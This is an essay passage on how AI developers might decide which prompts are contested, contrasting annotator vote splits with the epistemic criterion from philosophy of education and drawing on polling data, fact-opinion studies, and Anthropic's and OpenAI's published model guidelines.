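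Schools face a similar problem when they decide which questions to teach as controversial. Philosophers of education have debated whether disagreement alone is enough to qualify a question, and the main alternative is to require that each side have a reasonable case. The written rules that Anthropic and OpenAI give their models are closer to that alternative, while a flag based on votes measures only disagreement.

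### What the public disagrees about

In 2024, Gallup asked US adults whether vaccines cause autism. Thirteen percent said yes, 36 percent said no and 51 percent were unsure. In another Gallup poll that year, 37 percent said God created humans in their present form within roughly the last 10,000 years, while 58 percent thought humans had evolved, with or without God's guidance. In recent surveys by Yale and George Mason universities, about 60 percent of Americans attributed global warming mostly to human activity and about 28 percent mostly to natural changes.

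Gallup also asks Americans which kinds of behaviour are morally wrong. About nine in ten say it is wrong for married people to have affairs. About half say abortion is morally acceptable, and four in ten say it is wrong.

The table shows how these opinions would affect a vote among four annotators drawn at random from the US public, if each voted according to their opinion and anyone without a clear answer tossed a coin.

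| Question | Has evidence answered it? | Votes for the less popular side | Chance of a 2–2 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do vaccines cause autism? | Yes | 39% | 34% |
| Did humans evolve? | Yes | 40% | 34% |
| Do humans cause most global warming? | Yes | 34% | 30% |
| Is abortion morally wrong? | No | 45% | 37% |
| Are extramarital affairs morally wrong? | No | 10% | 5% |

A 2–2 vote is almost as likely on vaccines or evolution as on abortion, so it barely helps a developer tell factual questions from contested ones. More annotators would help only somewhat. A group of 20 would split 12–8 or closer about 69 percent of the time on abortion and 51 percent on vaccines.

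Most of the split on vaccines comes from people who are unsure, and an "unsure" button would identify them. The button would help little with evolution, where only about 5 percent gave no clear answer. Religious belief strongly influences views on evolution, so people's answers would probably stay the same on a retest and differ by group. This disagreement is linked to values, but the question still has a correct answer.

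### Telling facts from opinions

A developer could instead ask annotators directly whether a prompt has a correct answer. In *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News*, a Pew Research Center study, Mitchell, Gottfried and colleagues (2018) tested a similar skill by asking 5,035 US adults to tell five factual statements from five opinions. A statement counted as factual if objective evidence could prove or disprove it, and as an opinion if it reflected the speaker's beliefs and values. One factual statement was that Barack Obama was born in the United States, and one opinion was that abortion should be legal in most cases.

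About 72 percent of participants sorted at least three of the five factual statements correctly, and 78 percent did so for the five opinions. Random guessing would achieve this half the time. Perfect scores were further from chance, with 26 percent of participants getting all five factual statements right and 35 percent getting all five opinions right, compared with 3 percent expected from guessing.

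A majority sorted each of the ten statements correctly, so a large enough panel would have made no mistakes, but a small one could easily make some. Only 54 percent of participants recognised as factual the statement that immigrants in the country illegally have some constitutional rights. Five people drawn at random from the same population would sort that statement correctly by majority vote only 57 percent of the time.

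Errors also differed by party. The statement about Obama's birthplace was recognised as factual by 89 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans. Democrats were more likely to mistake for a fact the opinion that a $15 minimum wage was essential for the economy (37 percent, compared with 17 percent of Republicans). Adding annotators wouldn't correct this kind of bias if most of them came from the same party.

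Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, found that when people tried to tell facts from opinions, random and partisan mistakes together outnumbered correct answers. The more polarised people's feelings about the parties were, the more they saw their own side as holding facts and the other as holding opinions. The University of Illinois' *Study* (2024), a summary of the research, reports that 45.7 percent of respondents did no better than a coin flip. Education, cognitive ability, and knowledge of civics and current events were each associated with modestly better performance.

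Some partisans may knowingly give wrong answers to show support for their side, which is called expressive responding. Graham and Yair found in *Less Partisan but No More Competent* that an incentive to answer accurately narrowed the partisan gap but did not improve participants' overall performance on the task. A developer could therefore reduce partisan bias by rewarding accuracy, but would still get many wrong labels.

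Mondak told the University of Illinois that people can end up agreeing to disagree "even for questions of indisputable fact". If annotators treat a factual dispute that way, asking them whether the question has a correct answer could misclassify it as contested, just as counting their votes would.

### Consensus and the sense that a moral claim is true

Whether people think a moral question has a correct answer also depends partly on how many others they think agree. *The Perceived Objectivity of Ethical Beliefs* (Goodwin and Darley, 2009) reviewed evidence that people regard some moral beliefs as more objective than others, meaning closer to facts than to preferences. Beebe summarises their 2008 study as finding that participants considered ethical statements almost as objective as scientific claims, and more objective than claims about taste or social convention.

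In *Why are some moral beliefs perceived to be more objective than others* (2012), Goodwin and Darley found that participants considered statements condemning wrongdoing more objective than statements praising good behaviour. Participants also considered a moral belief more objective when they thought other people shared it. So if a developer asks annotators whether a moral question has a correct answer, their replies may partly be guesses about how the vote would go, and would then add less information to the vote count than they seem to.

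This habit may be rational. In *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols argue that consensus can be evidence that a moral claim is true for everyone rather than only relative to a culture or a person. People who think carefully should tend to arrive at a claim that is true for everyone, but their answers should vary more when the claim is relative. In the experiments, people used consensus this way.

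The inference is weaker when people haven't reached their views independently. A society that brings up nearly everyone to accept the same custom will have a consensus on it whether or not the custom is right. Annotators from one country could likewise agree on a question that people across the world disagree about.

People still think some answers are better than others when there is no consensus. Ayars and Nichols found that people who rejected universal moral truth tended to be moderate relativists, who still consider very unusual positions mistaken. A model that gave equal space to every view on a divisive moral question would be more permissive than many relativists.

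### When to teach a question as controversial

Teachers who teach a question directively try to persuade pupils of a particular answer, while those who teach it non-directively help pupils understand the competing answers without promoting one. A developer faces much the same choice when deciding whether a model should give an answer or describe several views.

A question is controversial under the behavioural criterion if people disagree about it, and under the epistemic criterion only if people can hold opposing views on it that are not contrary to reason. Hand (2007), in *Should we teach homosexuality as a controversial issue?*, credits the epistemic criterion to the philosopher Robert Dearden and defends it. Flagging questions that split annotators' votes applies a version of the behavioural criterion, with a handful of annotators representing the public.

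Hand objects that the behavioural criterion counts too many questions as contested. Some people deny that the earth is round, as Aldridge (2026) explains in *Reading Task*, a guide to Hand's paper, but teachers shouldn't present its shape as an open question. Requiring more disagreement doesn't fully solve this. A 10 percent threshold would exclude the Holocaust, which few people deny, but still include human evolution, which 37 percent of Americans reject.

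The behavioural criterion also makes a question's status depend on persuasion. If a campaign convinced enough people that a safe medicine was dangerous, the medicine's safety would count as controversial, and teachers would have to stop correcting the error just as it was spreading. Conversely, if everyone in a community accepted slavery, the criterion would give teachers there no reason to mention the case against slavery.

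Its main advantage is that anyone can apply it by counting, without deciding which views are reasonable. The epistemic criterion requires that decision, and people can disagree about it as much as about the original question.

In his own example, Hand examined three arguments that homosexual acts are morally wrong, judged none rationally defensible, and concluded that schools should teach pupils that such acts are acceptable. About a third of Americans still tell Gallup that gay and lesbian relations are morally wrong, so the question would be controversial under the behavioural criterion. Aldridge suggests that a critic could either reject the epistemic criterion or look for a defensible argument that Hand missed. A critic who did the latter would accept Hand's criterion but still classify the question differently.

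Hand also considers a political criterion, under which a moral question is controversial if the state's public values neither commend nor condemn either answer. He objects that this confuses teaching with coercion. A state shouldn't force people to eat healthily, but a school can encourage them to. Other critics want different standards for different subjects. According to Tillson's *When to teach for belief* (2017), the political education researchers Hess and McAvoy think a separate, "politically authentic" criterion is sometimes appropriate for political questions.

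Hand's criterion is particularly hard to apply to religious beliefs, as Cooling (2012) discusses in *What is a controversial issue?*. Believers and atheists often each consider their own view more reasonable, so a teacher who has to judge which views are rationally defensible may already be taking part in the dispute. In *Revisited* (2026), Hand surveys the objections since 2008 and argues that one of them, which he calls the "value worry", fails.

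Tillson argues that Hand's two main arguments for the epistemic criterion are defective, but defends a narrower version of the criterion. Under the full criterion, teachers should teach a claim as true if it is known to be true, correct it if it is known to be false, and present it as possible if it is unproven but still a serious option. Tillson would require this only for "momentous" claims, where a false belief could do serious harm. Vaccine safety is an obvious candidate.

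Tillson also objects that Hand defines directive teaching by the teacher's intention. On that definition, two teachers could behave identically and only one of them would be acting wrongly. Tillson considers exam marking as a more observable test: a teacher can mark "2 + 2 = 5" wrong, but not "blue is nicer than pink". This test suits reward models, whose scores work much like marks. A developer who trains a reward model to score every defence of abortion below every criticism of it is marking one moral view as wrong, even if nobody intended that.

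### The two criteria applied to three prompts

The epistemic criterion doesn't sort questions into facts and values, because evidence may be too weak to settle a factual question for now, and a value question may have only one defensible answer. For example, the date of the eruption of Thera, the volcano that is now the Greek island of Santorini, is still an open factual question. Archaeologists have traditionally dated the eruption to around 1500 BC through links with Egyptian history, while radiocarbon studies have often pointed to around 1600 BC.

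| Prompt | Behavioural criterion | Epistemic criterion | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do childhood vaccines cause autism? | Controversial | Not controversial | State that they don't, and explain the evidence |
| Is abortion morally wrong? | Controversial | Controversial | Explain the main positions and the reasons for them |
| When did Thera erupt? | Controversial among specialists, but not a public dispute | Controversial for now | Give the range of dates and say why they differ |

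The vaccine prompt separates the criteria most clearly, because many people doubt an answer that research has settled, but its wording still matters. The answer to "Are vaccines safe?" depends partly on how much risk is acceptable, because vaccines can have rare side effects. The answer to "Should the state make vaccination compulsory?" depends heavily on how people weigh personal freedom against public health.

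Abortion counts as controversial under each of the criteria. Philosophers defend opposing views about the moral status of a fetus and about a woman's rights over her own body, and evidence alone can't decide between them. Anyone convinced that one side's arguments all fail could still deny that the question is controversial, as Hand does about homosexuality. The result under the epistemic criterion is therefore less secure for abortion than for vaccines.

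A vote-based flag would be least reliable on the Thera prompt. Most annotators have never considered the date, so they might split by guessing or all accept the first date they find online. Neither result would reflect the dispute among specialists. Even if the flag marked the prompt, the right response would discuss evidence rather than values.

The U.S. Intellectual History Blog describes a scheme by Robertson, a philosopher of education, that captures these differences. Robertson applies the label "maximum controversy" only to persistent, emotional disputes over matters of public concern that also divide experts. Abortion fits that description. The dispute over vaccines and autism is mainly between experts and part of the public, while the one over Thera is mainly among experts. A developer could approximate the scheme by comparing experts' votes with those of ordinary annotators, but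 would first have to decide who counts as an expert on abortion.

### How developers tell models to treat contested topics

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic calls the final authority on its vision for Claude, describes how the company wants its models to behave. By default, Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to regard Claude as fair and trustworthy. Claude should generally not volunteer political opinions, and it should use neutral terms where possible and make the best case for most viewpoints when asked.

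In the January 2026 text, Anthropic also asks Claude to be factually accurate on politically sensitive topics. Claude should try to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". The effect of that phrase depends on whose consensus Anthropic means. The US public has no consensus on vaccines and autism, but medical researchers do. The request for accuracy suggests that the researchers' consensus should count here, which would make the rule close to the epistemic criterion.

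Another passage describes controversial subjects as ones where "reasonable people disagree". This combines the two criteria, because people must disagree and must be reasonable. The constitution treats ethics as an open field of inquiry, like unresolved questions in physics or mathematics. Hand likewise applies one standard to moral and factual claims, although he is more willing than Anthropic to declare a divisive moral question settled.

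Balance is a default that a company building a product on Claude can turn off, for example to give students one-sided material for debate practice. The topic is still contested, so a developer needs to know the purpose of a response as well as whether the question is contested.

OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how the company reorganised the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

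*On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0* lists two relevant rules from the 2025 version: a model should assume an objective point of view, and it should present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. Under the objectivity rule, a model should emphasise factual accuracy and describe the significant views on a disputed topic, especially those that reliable sources support. On moral questions it should usually give context without taking a stance, but it should state plainly that clear wrongs are wrong.

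This is also closer to the epistemic criterion, because how much attention a view gets depends partly on how well it is supported. The exception for clear wrongs covers value questions with near-universal agreement, for which a neutral tone would work badly. The rule about the opinion spectrum instead concerns what users may ask for. A user can get the strongest argument for a position without OpenAI endorsing it.

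Both companies leave the model to judge whether a topic is contested. This avoids treating a popular falsehood as an open question just because annotators disagree about it. But the model's judgment can also be wrong, and it comes partly from training on human votes. If annotators reward evasive answers about vaccines, a model could learn the behavioural criterion from their votes even though the written rules favour the epistemic one.

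### The cost of each mistake

Flagging a factual question as contested will probably lead to false balance, where a response gives similar weight to a well-supported view and a poorly supported one. Journalists made this mistake about climate change. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined articles in four major US newspapers from 1988 to 2002 and found that about half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to global warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain it.

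A balanced answer about vaccines and autism could mislead a parent even if every sentence were accurate. "Some people believe that vaccines cause autism" is true, but placing it beside the scientific finding suggests researchers are still divided. Ayars and Nichols showed that people draw conclusions from consensus about moral claims. If they do the same with factual claims, describing a false dispute may change what they believe.

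The opposite mistake is to present one side's answer to a value question as correct. A model that called abortion simply wrong, or simply acceptable, would tell tens of millions of Americans that their moral view is mistaken. Users might not realise that the developer had made a choice. Unrepresentative annotators can cause this mistake even if nobody intends it, as the Malaysian example suggested.

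Which mistake is worse depends partly on how often each one happens. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) draws on an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75 percent of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.01 percent involved asking Claude whom or what to vote for. Many of the political conversations were probably requests for facts, such as where a candidate stands on an issue.

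Suppose, generously, that all the 5.75 percent divide people evenly and that everyone agrees about the rest. If four annotators each make mistakes 20 percent of the time, only about 13 percent of their 2–2 votes would come from divided prompts. If every 2–2 vote flagged a prompt for a balanced answer, nearly seven prompts would get unnecessary balance for each divided prompt caught. The flag would then be worthwhile only if a one-sided answer to a contested question did about seven times as much harm, on average, as an unnecessarily balanced answer.

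No single ratio will suit every prompt, because unnecessary balance about a recipe wastes a few seconds of the user's time, while false balance about a vaccine could affect a child's health. Tillson's idea of momentous claims gives a developer a reason to check the evidence most carefully where a false belief would be most dangerous.

A developer can also avoid some of these problems by having the model treat the factual and contested parts of a prompt separately. If someone asks whether schools should require the measles vaccine, the model can state that the vaccine prevents measles and doesn't cause autism. It can then explain why people who accept both facts still disagree about a mandate.
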